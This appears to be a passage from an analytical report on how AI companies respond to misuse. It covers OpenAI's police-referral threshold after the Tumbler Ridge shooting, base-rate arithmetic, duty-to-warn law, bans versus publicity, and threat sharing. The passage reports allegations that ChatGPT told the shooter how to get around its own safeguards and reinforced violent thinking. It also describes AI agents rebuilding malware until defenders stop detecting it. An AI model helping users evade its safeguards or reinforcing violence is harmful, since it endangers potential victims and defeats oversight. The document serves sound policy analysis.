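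*오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (정, 2026) presents the South Korean lawyer Jung Ho-sun's analysis that OpenAI could have been negligent even if a conversation fell below its threshold for reporting to the police. The company set that threshold itself, and a court may decide it was too high. Altman's apology likewise doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke any law.

The plaintiffs also claim that ChatGPT's design led it to accept and reinforce violent thinking. If they are right, OpenAI's failure began before anyone had to consider a referral, and a better reporting rule would have addressed only part of it.

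### The fight over the chat logs

Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that British Columbia asked OpenAI for the shooter's conversations and the company refused. OpenAI had given information to the police, but it did not want the public to read the logs.

OpenAI also argued in September that the cases should be heard in Canada because the witnesses, the police and the mental-health providers were in British Columbia, where a Californian court could not subpoena them. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that the cases would overlap with Canada's examination of its own institutions. The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. They added that under British Columbia's wrongful-death law some families could recover little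 more than funeral costs.

On 18 November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits. Its two main arguments, according to McIntyre (2026) in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, were that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, covers conversations with a chatbot as it covers books and video games. The free-speech argument seems better suited to the complaints about ChatGPT's replies than to the complaint that OpenAI didn't warn the police, because failing to report something isn't much like publishing a book.

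By then some of the conversations were already public. The magazine Mother Jones had published two articles that autumn, one reporting that ChatGPT had told the shooter how to get around its own safeguards. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the logs sealed. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that she ordered their release on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, which the plaintiffs had asked the court to withhold. The plaintiffs had also asked it to withhold possible sexual content involving a minor, but Corley refused because ChatGPT's replies to a user who said she was a minor are central to the case.

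OpenAI had cited the RCMP's investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the US Stored Communications Act. Corley noted that the police had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. She did not rule that the statute never protects chatbot conversations, but her finding is a bad sign for companies that hope to rely on it. Facebook had more success with the statute when The Gambia sought private messages for its genocide case.

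If OpenAI had deleted the conversations in June 2025, nobody could now read them in court, and that may tempt other companies to keep less. Jung argues instead that providers should record who decided, why, and with whose approval, in a form that nobody can alter later. Such a record would have settled the argument about Lehane by now.

### How OpenAI's threshold changed

In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI said in a blog post that it might refer a case to the police if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". Many readers were angry that it would report anyone at all (Al-Sibai, *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*). Six months later, the company was criticized for reporting too little.

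The current test is an "imminent and credible risk" to others, which sounds almost the same. The main change is that OpenAI's reviewers can now refer a user who hasn't mentioned the target, the means and the timing of an attack, if other signs suggest that one may be close. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

A user might write for weeks about hating a former workplace, ask about weapons and say that people there will soon be sorry, without naming a day or a person. A reviewer looking for a stated plan would probably only ban the account. Under the flexible test, the same reviewer could ask an expert whether these signs together are alarming enough to refer the case.

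OpenAI says that trained staff first review anything its automated systems flag, and may dismiss it, ban the user or pass it on. A smaller number of cases then get a deeper investigation with structured criteria. The company may also contact people other than the police. It can notify a parent who has linked an account to a teenager's if it detects acute distress, and in April it was planning to let adults choose a trusted contact. A relative may be a better person to tell than a police officer if the main danger is to the user, though a relative may also be the user's target.

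O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with experts "several months" before her letter, so some of the changes may have been in place before the shooting. She didn't mention any review of old bans under the new criteria. Such a review would be a sensible use of stored records. A company that lowers its threshold could check the accounts it has recently banned for violence and refer those that now qualify. If it no longer has the records, it can apply the new threshold only to new cases.

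After a massacre, the company can easily promise that it would now report the person responsible, but the difficulty is how many harmless people it would also report under a looser test.

### A billion users and a thousand planners

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 1,000 of whom are planning violence. Its classifier flags 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users. These numbers are invented, and a real classifier might do much worse.

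The classifier flags 900 planners. It also flags about 100,000 other people, because one ten-thousandth of a billion is 100,000. The chance that a flagged user is really planning violence is therefore

900 / (900 + 100,000) ≈ 0.9%

or about one in 112. If the company sent every flag to the police, officers would investigate 111 harmless people for each planner. The classifier isn't bad at its job. Planners are so rare that even a tiny error rate among everybody else produces far more false flags than true ones.

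Human review can help a great deal at little cost. Reading all 100,900 flags at ten minutes each would take about 16,800 hours, or the yearly work of ten people. It is harder to decide how sure reviewers should be before they call the police. Suppose a cautious team, which insists on a clear plan, keeps half of the real cases and one in 1,000 of the false ones, while a more flexible team keeps 90 per cent of the real cases and one in 100 of the false ones.

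| Stage | Planners | Other people | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | One in a million |
| Flagged by the classifier | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Referred by the cautious team | 450 | 100 | 82% |
| Referred by the flexible team | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |

The flexible team refers 360 more planners and 900 more harmless people, or two and a half additional mistakes for each additional planner. Many people would accept that if a police visit were just an awkward conversation, but fewer would if visits often ended in an arrest or a shooting. The choice of threshold therefore depends on what the police do, which the provider doesn't control.

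Some errors would remain however carefully reviewers read. The classifier has missed 100 planners, whose conversations never reach a reviewer. A reviewer may also mistake a planner who writes calmly for someone harmless, or a novelist who writes vividly for a planner, and can't visit either of them. Reviewers also rarely learn how a case turned out. If they dismiss a flag and nothing happens, they were probably right, but if they refer someone and nothing happens, the user may have been harmless or the police may have prevented an attack.

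A review can also reverse a correct decision. eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions* describes a complaint from a woman who says that a ChatGPT user stalked her. She alleges that OpenAI deactivated the user's account in August 2025 after an automated flag, then restored it after a human review, and that she sent the company a formal notice of abuse that November. If her allegations are true, the company eventually had a report from the person in danger, which an ordinary classifier doesn't provide.

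The base-rate problem is a strong argument against sending automated flags straight to the police. It is a weaker defence of OpenAI's decision about Tumbler Ridge, because people had read those conversations. If the plaintiffs are right that trained reviewers found the threat credible, the account was one of the few that remained after review, rather than just one of 100,900 flags.

### The harm of reporting too many people

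A false report can put someone in danger. Critics of OpenAI's policy pointed out that armed officers are often poorly trained to calm a person in a mental-health crisis. Briefly's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* mentions a man whom police had killed in such a crisis earlier that year. Someone could also impersonate another person in a chat to try to get police sent to that person's home. The provider may not know where the user is, so officers could go to the wrong address.

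The other danger is that someone frightened by their own thoughts may type nothing if they expect to be reported to the police, and so miss a reply that could have steered them towards help. OpenAI seems to accept this argument for people who might harm themselves. In 2025 it said it was not referring such cases to the police "given the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions", as quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'*.

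Nobody has good figures on how often either harm follows from a chatbot referral. OpenAI publishes how often governments ask it for data. From July to December 2025, it received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. These figures don't include users the company reported on its own initiative. O'Leary promised more openness about reporting to the police. A count of referrals would help, but the police would also have to tell the company how many turned out to be justified.

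### Does a company have a legal duty to warn?

The plaintiffs' main precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told clinicians at a University of California hospital that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who questioned him, found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. He later killed her, and her parents sued. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten.

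The clinicians in the Tarasoff case called the police, but nobody warned Tarasoff. Californian therapists can now meet their duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the threatened person and the police. According to Lior's *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026), 29 American states impose a duty to warn or protect, another 17 permit therapists to disclose threats, and four have no such rule.

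Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the school, argues that OpenAI has a similar duty because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor the chatbot is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law. That is a good answer to a claim based on the state's 1985 statute, but the court created the original duty nine years earlier, and another court could extend it to a new relationship.

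OpenAI's position is also a little awkward, because Altman has suggested that conversations with an AI might deserve the confidentiality that therapy patients have, and this invites questions about whether the company has a therapist's duties too. Ryan Calo, co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, answered that even a therapist's confidentiality has limits when someone is about to come to harm, according to Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026).

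Lior favours a narrow duty because a provider may be the only one that knows of a danger, and it usually owes its users less confidentiality than a therapist does. But Lior also sees serious problems with such a duty, since even trained psychotherapists struggle to predict violence and chatbot users often threaten nobody in particular. A provider that reads a vague threat against "everyone" can call the police but, unlike Poddar's clinicians, has no specific victim to warn.

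A broad duty might also lead companies to monitor less, to avoid learning anything that could make them liable. VOX-Pol's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* raises this concern, though Lior thinks courts would probably reject such deliberate ignorance. Jung describes the same difficulty for companies, since a provider that examines conversations may bear more responsibility than one that never looks. He adds that in South Korea a company risks being accused of negligence if it stays silent and of breaking privacy law if it reports a user.

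These objections are reasons not to make providers search for dangerous users. They are weaker once trained staff have read a conversation and concluded that it contains a credible threat to life. A duty to report that begins at that point would cover the case the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs describe and require no new surveillance. Companies that report honestly but turn out to be wrong would still need some legal protection.

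Evidence from therapists is still a reason for caution. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that introduced duty-to-warn laws at different times and estimated that mandatory laws increased homicides by 5 per cent. Patients may have avoided treatment or hidden their intentions, and therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. Comparisons between states can mislead because other things changed in the same years, and the finding may not apply to chatbots, which have far more users and much weaker relationships with them. But the result shows that a duty to warn could plausibly cause more deaths than it prevents.

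Canada is considering a softer approach. Its proposed online safety law, Bill C-34, would require chatbot services to take emergency measures in a crisis, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. That summary lists no duty to call the police, but a new regulator could issue guidance on when services should call them, as GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* explains. An article in The Epoch Times, which a Canadian civil-liberties group republished, predicts that companies facing large fines and unclear duties would report too much.

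### Child sexual abuse material

American law leaves providers much less choice about child sexual abuse material. A provider that learns of apparent abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation that runs a national tip line. It must also preserve the contents of the report for one year. In the REPORT Act of 2024, Congress extended this period from 90 days because investigators often reached a case after the evidence was gone. The law doesn't require providers to search for the material, although many do.

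A report from OpenAI may include information about the user and the child, along with the illegal material itself. NCMEC reviews the report and passes it to the police. In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had sent 75,027 reports in the first half of that year, compared with 947 in the first half of 2024. OpenAI can send several reports about one user or one image, as well as supplements to earlier reports, so there can be more reports than offenders. ChatGPT also had more users in 2025 than a year earlier, and more ways for them to upload pictures.

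Industry-wide figures are even harder to interpret. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that NCMEC had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, up from 67,000 the year before. The vast majority came from Amazon, which had found the material in data it had gathered to train AI models. NCMEC said it could not act on Amazon's reports because they gave so little information about where the images came from. Amazon replied that it had obtained the data from outside sources and lacked those details. It had also set its scanning to err on the side of flagging too much.

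Amazon had complied with the duty to report, but the police still had almost nothing to investigate. A useful report needs to identify an account, a time and a source, and to make clear whether a person has looked at the material. Reports of violent threats would need the same details. A law that punished companies for failing to report but allowed vague reports could easily produce a million reports that nobody can use.

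The comparison has limits, because an image of abuse is usually illegal in itself. Software can match a copy of a known image with very few errors, and the reviewer doesn't have to predict what the user will do next. A violent conversation is often legal, and its importance depends on that prediction. The preservation rule is easier to apply to violent conversations. A provider that refers a threat could keep the relevant conversations for a year, so that they still exist if overworked police are slow to ask for them.

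### Telling the people in danger

Police referrals are poorly suited to most misuse. The members of the imaginary fraud ring may live in one country, their victims in ten others and the provider's investigators in yet another. There may be no police force with both the authority and the time to act. But the victims could stop sending money today if someone told them about the fraud.

Organisations are the easiest victims to warn, because a company or ministry usually has a security team that can check a warning against its own records. The provider can tell that team which systems the attacker seems to have entered, and when, without revealing a whole conversation. When Anthropic investigated the Chinese state-backed hacking campaign it described in November 2025, it notified affected organisations as well as the authorities.

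Government agencies can pass on such warnings, with encouraging results. In March 2023 the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, announced that it had warned more than 60 organisations of early signs of a ransomware attack since the start of the year. It confirmed that many of them had dealt with the intruders before losing data or access to their files. Warnings need to arrive quickly, because an attacker may need only hours or days to lock files after breaking in. CISA didn't compare these organisations with similar ones that got no warning, but when a warned organisation removes an intruder before the attack begins, that is fairly direct evidence that the warning helped.

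Individuals are harder to reach. In the scam that OpenAI investigated, the scammers' status reports identified the victims, but a chat may include a victim's name without an address. An unexpected fraud warning from an AI company would also look much like a scam. It may be better for the provider to tell the dating site, the bank or the police, and let someone the victim recognises make contact.

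In Operation Level Up, which began in January 2024, the FBI identifies people who are probably still paying cryptocurrency investment scammers and contacts them. By January 2025 it had notified about 4,300 victims, roughly three-quarters of whom hadn't known they were being cheated. The FBI estimated that it had saved them about $285 million, though that figure depends on guesses about how much more they would have paid. It also referred 42 of them to specialists because they were at risk of suicide, which is a good reason not to deliver this kind of news by automated email.

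Technology companies also warn people when governments may be spying on them. Apple began sending such notices in November 2021. After several Thai activists who received one asked for help, Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates digital surveillance, and its partners identified at least 30 people in Thailand whose phones had been infected with the spyware Pegasus. The first notices led investigators to victims who might otherwise never have known about the infections.

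An AI provider could do something similar for the dissidents and journalists whose names it finds in surveillance cases. It would have to be careful, since a notice could frighten someone who was never in danger, or reach a phone that the spies already control. But banning the spy's chatbot account doesn't alert the targets, and people who know about the surveillance can change phones, warn friends or leave the country.

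## Does publicity stop misuse better than a quiet ban?

A provider can ban an account within minutes, without identifying the user, persuading the police or waiting for lawyers to approve a report. If a scammer is about to write to another victim, that speed matters more than publishing a case study. It also matters for propaganda. *Counter-FIMI* (Colley, 2026), a review of the evidence on foreign influence operations for a research centre linked to NATO, notes that most engagement with a post comes within a few hours. Removing the post a week later therefore achieves very little.

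### What a ban leaves running

A ban hardly affects some users. In June 2025 OpenAI described a Russian-speaking malware developer who signed up for ChatGPT with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one improvement to the code, and then abandoned the account. OpenAI called the operation ScopeCreep and banned all the accounts it had found, but the developer had presumably finished with most of them already.

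Replacement accounts can also be easy to get. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes more than 575,000 dormant Facebook accounts, created mostly in Pakistan, which the company thinks somebody was storing for scammers to use later. Anyone with access to such a stockpile can replace a banned account the same day.

Many banned users try again. A marketing company in the Philippines had used ChatGPT to write thousands of political comments, and OpenAI believes it tried several times to return after its ban. An Iranian influence operation that OpenAI disrupted in August 2024 was back by the following June. The original operation wrote for X, Instagram and its own websites, while the returning users posted only on X and seemed more careful to keep their projects apart. OpenAI also missed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account, so a ban can fail even against a person acting alone.

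Closing an account doesn't recover anything the user has stolen. For example, when suspected affiliates of the hacking group ShinyHunters put a technology provider's stolen data on a public website to press the company for a ransom, Anthropic could take away their access to Claude but couldn't recover the data.

The same group stole API keys, which are passwords that let software use a company's AI account. The attackers used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If a provider blocks a stolen key, it cuts off both the attacker and the customer who owns the key. The customer will probably create a new one. Unless the provider explains what happened, the customer may never look for the break-in, and the thieves can take the new key as well. In such a case, a completely quiet ban may not protect even the provider's own service for long.

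A banned user can also switch to another company's model, or to one that no company controls. OpenAI banned accounts connected with two Chinese hacking groups, Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda. Some of the users had been asking ChatGPT for help installing models such as DeepSeek's on their own machines, where nobody could ban them.

### Why investigators sometimes wait

Investigators may learn more if they leave an account open for a while. The ScopeCreep developer pasted error messages and code into ChatGPT, which gave OpenAI a view of the servers that controlled the malware. Another group behaved like North Korean workers who get remote jobs under false identities. It used ChatGPT at every step from writing résumés to answering interview questions, so OpenAI could give other companies and the authorities useful information about each stage of the scheme. An immediate ban would have cut off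 this evidence, though OpenAI doesn't say how long it watched in either case.

A small calculation shows when waiting might be worthwhile. Suppose investigators have found one of the fraud ring's five accounts. If they ban it at once and need *T* more days to find the other four, the ring gets 4*T* further days of use, counting each account separately. If they watch for five days, find all five accounts and ban them together, the ring gets 25. Watching does less harm only if

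4*T* > 25, or *T* > 6.25 days

Watching is therefore worthwhile only if the other accounts would probably survive for about a week after a hasty ban. This calculation favors watching, because it assumes that the investigators will find everything in five days. If they find nothing new, they have given the ring five extra days on the first account and gained nothing.

Those five days may do almost no harm if the case is a network of propaganda accounts with no readers, but they can be disastrous if it is hacking. Anthropic reports that the ShinyHunters affiliates went from first access to bulk data theft at one software company within hours. In another break-in, they used one stolen developer credential to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. One affiliate extracted more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, so the theft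 would have been over before an investigator who watched for a weekend took any action.

The best-known case for patience is the FBI's operation against Hive, a ransomware group. The FBI secretly entered Hive's network in July 2022 and stayed there until it shut the group down the following January. According to the US Department of Justice, agents gave decryption keys to more than 300 organisations under attack during those months, which saved them from ransom demands of about $130 million. The FBI could justify waiting because it could reduce the harm while it watched.

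An AI provider is in a more awkward position, because its own model keeps helping the criminal while the account stays open. It can lessen the harm by refusing the worst requests or by privately warning the organisations under attack. If it can do neither, it should probably cut the user off and accept that it will learn less. Providers rarely publish both the date they first suspected a user and the date of the ban, but doing so could help outsiders judge these decisions.

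### Meta's evidence for displacement

Meta wrote in August 2026 that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". The admission is welcome because companies usually prefer to report successes. Meta supports the claim with several kinds of evidence, some much stronger than others.

The most detailed evidence concerns Doppelganger, a Russian influence campaign that began in 2022 with fake websites imitating established news organisations. Meta exposed it that year and linked it to the Social Design Agency, a Russian public relations firm. By late 2024 Doppelganger was running huge numbers of crude advertisements on Meta's platforms, mostly a line of text over a picture, with no link. Meta says it usually blocks them before anyone sees them.

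The advertisements suddenly stopped in late January 2026. They returned in March, aimed at Hungary before its election, and by late May they were again targeting France and Germany. Meta doesn't explain the pause. Its own defences, a gap in funding or a change of plan in Moscow may have caused it.

Meanwhile, the people behind Doppelganger had started several smaller campaigns. In one of Meta's cases, 21 accounts and pages linked to the Social Design Agency targeted the European Union and Ukraine. Two other cases came from ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by Moscow's city government. One promoted a pro-Russian party in Armenia, and the other combined opinion polls with propaganda in Moldova, the United States and elsewhere.

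Meta argues that constant pressure lowers the quality of such campaigns and reduces their reach. That may be true overall, but Meta also describes the new campaigns' targeting as more fluid and their material as more varied than Doppelganger's. About 9,600 accounts followed the Armenian network's Facebook pages and about 10,400 followed its Instagram accounts, though some of those followers may have been fake. If Meta's defences pushed the operators from advertisements that nobody saw to pages that thousands of accounts followed, the change was not clearly a success.

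Meta also did not always stop the advertisements. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design*, based on leaked files from the Social Design Agency, found more than 8,000 political advertisements linked to the firm on Meta's platforms, including some that ran after Western governments had sanctioned it. Doppelganger's operators also learned from being blocked, without needing a public report. Tech Policy Press' *Old Meets New in Online Influence* describes how they submitted slightly different versions of a rejected advertisement, including a series that mixed politics with croissants, to see what would get through.

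Operators can also concentrate on whichever platform enforces its rules least. CeMAS (2024), a German research organisation, found Doppelganger posts still available on X after people had reported the campaigns to the company and European regulators had opened a review. Better enforcement at Meta could have little effect on those posts.

The evidence of displacement is thinner for scam compounds, which are guarded sites, mainly in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, where criminals force trafficked workers to defraud people online. Meta points to raids in the United Arab Emirates and the arrest of more than a thousand foreign nationals in Sri Lanka as signs that the business is spreading. But the raids and arrests may only mean that police in those countries have started looking for scammers. Meta first says that enforcement "coincided with" these signs, but by the end of its chapter on fraud it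 attributes the changes entirely to enforcement, without adding evidence that enforcement caused them.

The case of Intellexa, which sells the Predator spyware with its subsidiary Cytrox, is simpler. Meta has tracked Cytrox since 2021 and recently caught it using fake accounts to test its methods on Facebook Messenger and Instagram, despite international sanctions and earlier removals. This is good evidence that the company persisted, but it doesn't show whether exposure lost Intellexa customers or raised its costs.

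Displacement can also happen within a platform. Meta says better detection helped to cut user reports about the most frequently impersonated celebrities by over 80 per cent. The scammers then increasingly posed as doctors, soldiers and financial advisers, whom victims find harder to check. Meta gives no figure for total fraud before and after the change, so the drop in reports could reflect a large reduction in fraud or mostly a shift in whom scammers impersonate.

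### A propaganda firm that collected its own bad press

Bans may mainly move threat actors around, and the case of the Social Design Agency gives reason to doubt that publicity discourages them.

In September 2024 the US Justice Department released a large amount of information about Doppelganger, and a few weeks later European newspapers reported on files leaked from the firm. Thomas Rid, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, saw the files and wrote about them in Foreign Affairs, as Jurecic, Rid and Patja (2024) recount. Rid argues that the firm treated Western exposure as proof of its success. Investigators and journalists meant to embarrass the propagandists, who could instead show the coverage to their paymasters in the Kremlin as evidence that the West was worried.

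The firm had an obvious reason to do this. It could count its output, and CEPA's *We're Winning, Say Russia's Fake News Manufacturers* reports that the firm fabricated 33.9 million social media comments in the first third of 2024 alone. But it could not easily show that the comments had changed anybody's mind. Free coverage in a government report or newspaper article that expressed alarm about the firm's work was far more impressive.

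Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, using more than 3,000 leaked documents. They found that people had overestimated the campaign's impact, and that countermeasures had not worked as intended. The firm had even exploited them to strengthen its position.

In May 2026, *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) described a second leak. The new files cover operations throughout 2025 and plans for 2026, so the first leak had not ended the work. One file describes an operation in which men left pigs' heads outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris, and ends with a long list of news articles about the attack. In an exchange, a user sends a Russian official a link to a German broadcaster's report on vandalised cars and writes, "Deutsche Welle is writing about us".

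These newer examples support Rid's argument less well than they first seem to. Newspapers were reporting crimes, often before anyone had connected them to Russia, and the operation depended on that coverage. An article that exposes Russian involvement can instead spoil the attempt to set French Muslims and Jews against each other. A better example is the firm's file on a false story that Ukraine's president had bought his mother a luxury apartment. In it, the firm acknowledges that fact-checkers had debunked the story, but still claims over 86 million views.

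These files are also hard to rely on because a contractor that reports everything as a success will report its own exposure as one too. They show that the firm boasted about its publicity, but not that the Kremlin would have stopped paying without it. A record of budget decisions would be much stronger evidence than more press clippings.

The second leak also contains signs that exposure hurt the firm. After the first leak, an official in the presidential administration demanded to know why the firm had kept notes of closed meetings. By June 2025 someone was disconnecting the cameras and microphones on office laptops, planning a change of software, and reporting on the movements of the firm's own director. In *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, gnidaproject sees evidence in the same files that the administration also coordinated with another Russian influence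 operation. If so, internal distrust may have been a nuisance without stopping much of the work.

The leak of internal papers embarrassed the firm in front of its client and showed that it couldn't keep a secret. A company's threat report that lists fake accounts may do neither. The leaked files are a good reason to avoid sensational coverage of foreign propaganda, but a weak reason to avoid publishing a threat report which states that hardly anyone read the propaganda. Colley thinks Doppelganger arguably received far more attention than its impact warranted, so a company that reports how small the audience was, as well as how large the effort was, may leave the propagandists with less to boast about.

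### What exposure has cost threat actors

Exposure or punishment has sometimes measurably disrupted attackers. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant publicly identified the hacking group APT1 as a unit of the Chinese army and published thousands of indicators for detecting its attacks. The group became quieter and abandoned some of its tools and servers. About three months later, Mandiant estimated that the group had returned to 60 to 70 per cent of its earlier activity, attacking many of the same victims from new servers.

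Some of the other cases Colley describes involve sanctions or criminal charges, which go far beyond publicity, but governments usually need documented evidence before they can use either.

| Action | Immediate effect | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant names APT1, 2013 | The group cuts its activity and drops tools and servers | It recovers most of its activity within about three months |
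| European ban on the Russian broadcaster RT, March 2022 | Visits from search engines fall by 100 per cent, from social media by 70 per cent, and worldwide by 18 per cent | RT uses copies of its website and other people's YouTube channels |
| US charges over Tenet Media, which RT secretly funded, 2024 | Tenet closes and loses a YouTube account with 316,000 subscribers | The long-term effect is unclear |
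| Western sanctions on the Social Design Agency | The firm and its associates face financial and travel restrictions | In 2026 it still has access to businesses in at least four European countries |

The RT figures are the most precise measure of a short-term setback. RT lost all its visitors from search engines but less than a fifth of its total traffic, presumably because most of its audience reached the site in other ways or lived where the ban didn't apply. It then had to spend time and money getting around the ban. Colley says account removals usually produce "slowdowns rather than shutdowns", which fits the cases in the table fairly well. Tenet is a partial exception because the company closed, but RT could still pay someone else.

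In May 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on 49 more people who worked for the Social Design Agency, including writers and translators. Doppelganger's usual advertisements aimed at France and Germany resumed that month. The sanctions may still matter to a translator who wants to travel or change jobs, and any difficulty the firm has in hiring would take longer to appear.

A slowdown can be very valuable if it comes at the right time. An influence operation that goes quiet in the last month of an election campaign loses its best opportunity, even if it returns afterwards. A hacking group that spends three months rebuilding has less time to steal. But a government-funded group can often absorb these setbacks, and evidence that a group suffered a setback doesn't show that the setback deterred it from another operation.

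Colley says such a decision is hard to detect because threat actors rarely explain why they changed their minds, and nobody can directly observe operations they chose not to begin. Colley found hardly any research on how disruption affects their decisions. This uncertainty applies as much to quiet bans as to publicity.

None of the cases in this section has a proper comparison group. Testing whether publicity works better than a quiet ban would require similar threat actors, some publicized and some quietly banned, and a way to detect when they came back. The available cases don't provide this. The threat actors in published cases are unusual and would probably return more often than the average scammer whatever the company did, so a simple comparison would make publicity look less effective than it is.

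There is also an opposite bias, which makes quiet bans look more effective. Investigators may watch more carefully for a well-known group and recognise it sooner when it returns. OpenAI disclosed the Iranian operation's return partly because it had already disclosed the original operation. If a quietly banned fraud ring comes back, nobody outside the company is likely to hear about it, so the ban may appear to have worked.

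A provider could get better evidence without putting anyone in danger. It could ban comparable networks and warn the victims immediately, then randomly choose which case studies to publish right away and which to hold for three months. Comparing how many networks from each group returned during those months would give some idea of publication's effect. The comparison would miss users who moved to other services unless several companies took part.

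After removing accounts connected with a terrorist organisation in Colombia, Meta tested the effect of sending educational messages to about 20,000 young people who had been in contact with such networks. It reports "a robust causal effect on account deactivation", but not the size of the effect. The experiment concerned people at risk of recruitment rather than the recruiters, so it provides little evidence about deterrence. It does suggest that companies can test their interventions.

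### When one company's finding lets another act

It is easier to show that sharing information helped somebody act. ScopeCreep's developer distributed the malware through a public code repository that imitated a popular gaming tool. Banning the ChatGPT accounts alone would have left the repository online, and people would have kept downloading the malware. OpenAI contacted the company hosting the repository and worked with it to take the files down.

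OpenAI says only that this "may have" limited the damage. Some samples of the malware had reached VirusTotal, a service where people check suspicious files, but OpenAI saw no sign of widespread distribution. The host might have found the repository on its own a week later. Even so, the link between the warning and the removal is much clearer than any link between a threat report and a criminal's later behaviour.

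Companies also receive warnings that help them find misuse. A lead from Meta helped OpenAI find and ban the accounts behind a Chinese operation that wrote posts on both sides of American political arguments. Meta used email addresses from an American centre that coordinates work on fraud against older people to find more than 2,000 accounts belonging to a West African scam network. Much of what those accounts did on Facebook and Instagram was only preparation, so Meta might not have recognised it without the addresses. A partner in another sharing programme reported a few suspicious advertising accounts to Meta, which led it to a network of over 10,000 accounts and other assets that targeted older Americans with false offers of government benefits. Meta then shared the scammers' web domains with its partners.

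In the largest recent example, in May 2026, Meta, other companies and police forces acted together against scam centres. Meta removed more than 1.4 million accounts, pages and groups. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase froze over $3 million, Microsoft suspended about 20,000 accounts, and SpaceX cut off thousands of satellite internet kits. Thai police made 63 arrests. No single company could have done all of this by banning its own users. The operation's lasting value is uncertain, because Meta doesn't report whether people lost less money to scams afterwards, and $3 million is a small sum for an international criminal business.

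Almost all of these examples involve private sharing rather than publicity. The hosting company needed to know quickly which repository to remove, and didn't need a public account of the developer's methods. Publication has helped investigators who weren't on anyone's contact list to recognise an operation. Microsoft's article on the thefts from hotel guests helped Anthropic in this way, though there is no evidence that it prevented an attack.

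Private sharing also depends on knowing whom to tell. OpenAI could identify ScopeCreep's hosting company from the evidence it had. If it had found only a general method for deceiving gamers, many companies might have needed the warning, and a public report would have reached more of them than private warnings.

### Malware that changes when someone detects it

The Russian group behind the hotel thefts, called GTG-20006 by Anthropic, has made some shared findings much less useful. Its activity matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. Anthropic found that the group had targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies and makers of military drones, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

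Spies have always replaced their tools after defenders learned to recognise them. Replacing them used to take skilled people a good deal of time, so each detection slowed the spies down. The group GTG-20006 handed much of this work to AI agents. Some agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware. If a product did, the agents kept altering and rebuilding the malware until the product no longer detected it. People stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

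A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that defenders take *d* days to detect a new version and share its fingerprint, after which every target blocks it. The attacker then needs *r* days to build a replacement. Over many rounds, the malware works for a share of the time equal to

*d* / (*d* + *r*)

| Time to detect and share | Attacker needs ten days to rebuild | Attacker needs one hour to rebuild |
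|---|---|---|
| Ten days | 50% | 99.6% |
| One day | 9% | 96% |

Faster sharing cuts the malware's working time from 50 per cent to 9 per cent if the attacker needs ten days to rebuild a tool, but it barely helps if the attacker needs only an hour. These numbers are invented, and Anthropic doesn't say how long GTG-20006 took to rebuild a tool or how often it succeeded. It does say that attackers can outpace defenders "at least in theory". The model also assumes that every target blocks a shared indicator immediately, which is too optimistic.

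Some of the group's malware also stopped the victim's computer from receiving security updates. Even if a security company had a fingerprint for the malware's latest version, the infected machine would never get it.

Even an indicator published late can help an organisation discover past break-ins. The organisation can search its records for an old internet address and find that somebody broke in last spring, as long as it has kept its logs for long enough. The attackers can rebuild their malware, but they can't easily change a log that the victim has stored safely elsewhere. Indicators are less useful for blocking the next attack, because a list of fingerprints may be out of date before anyone publishes it.

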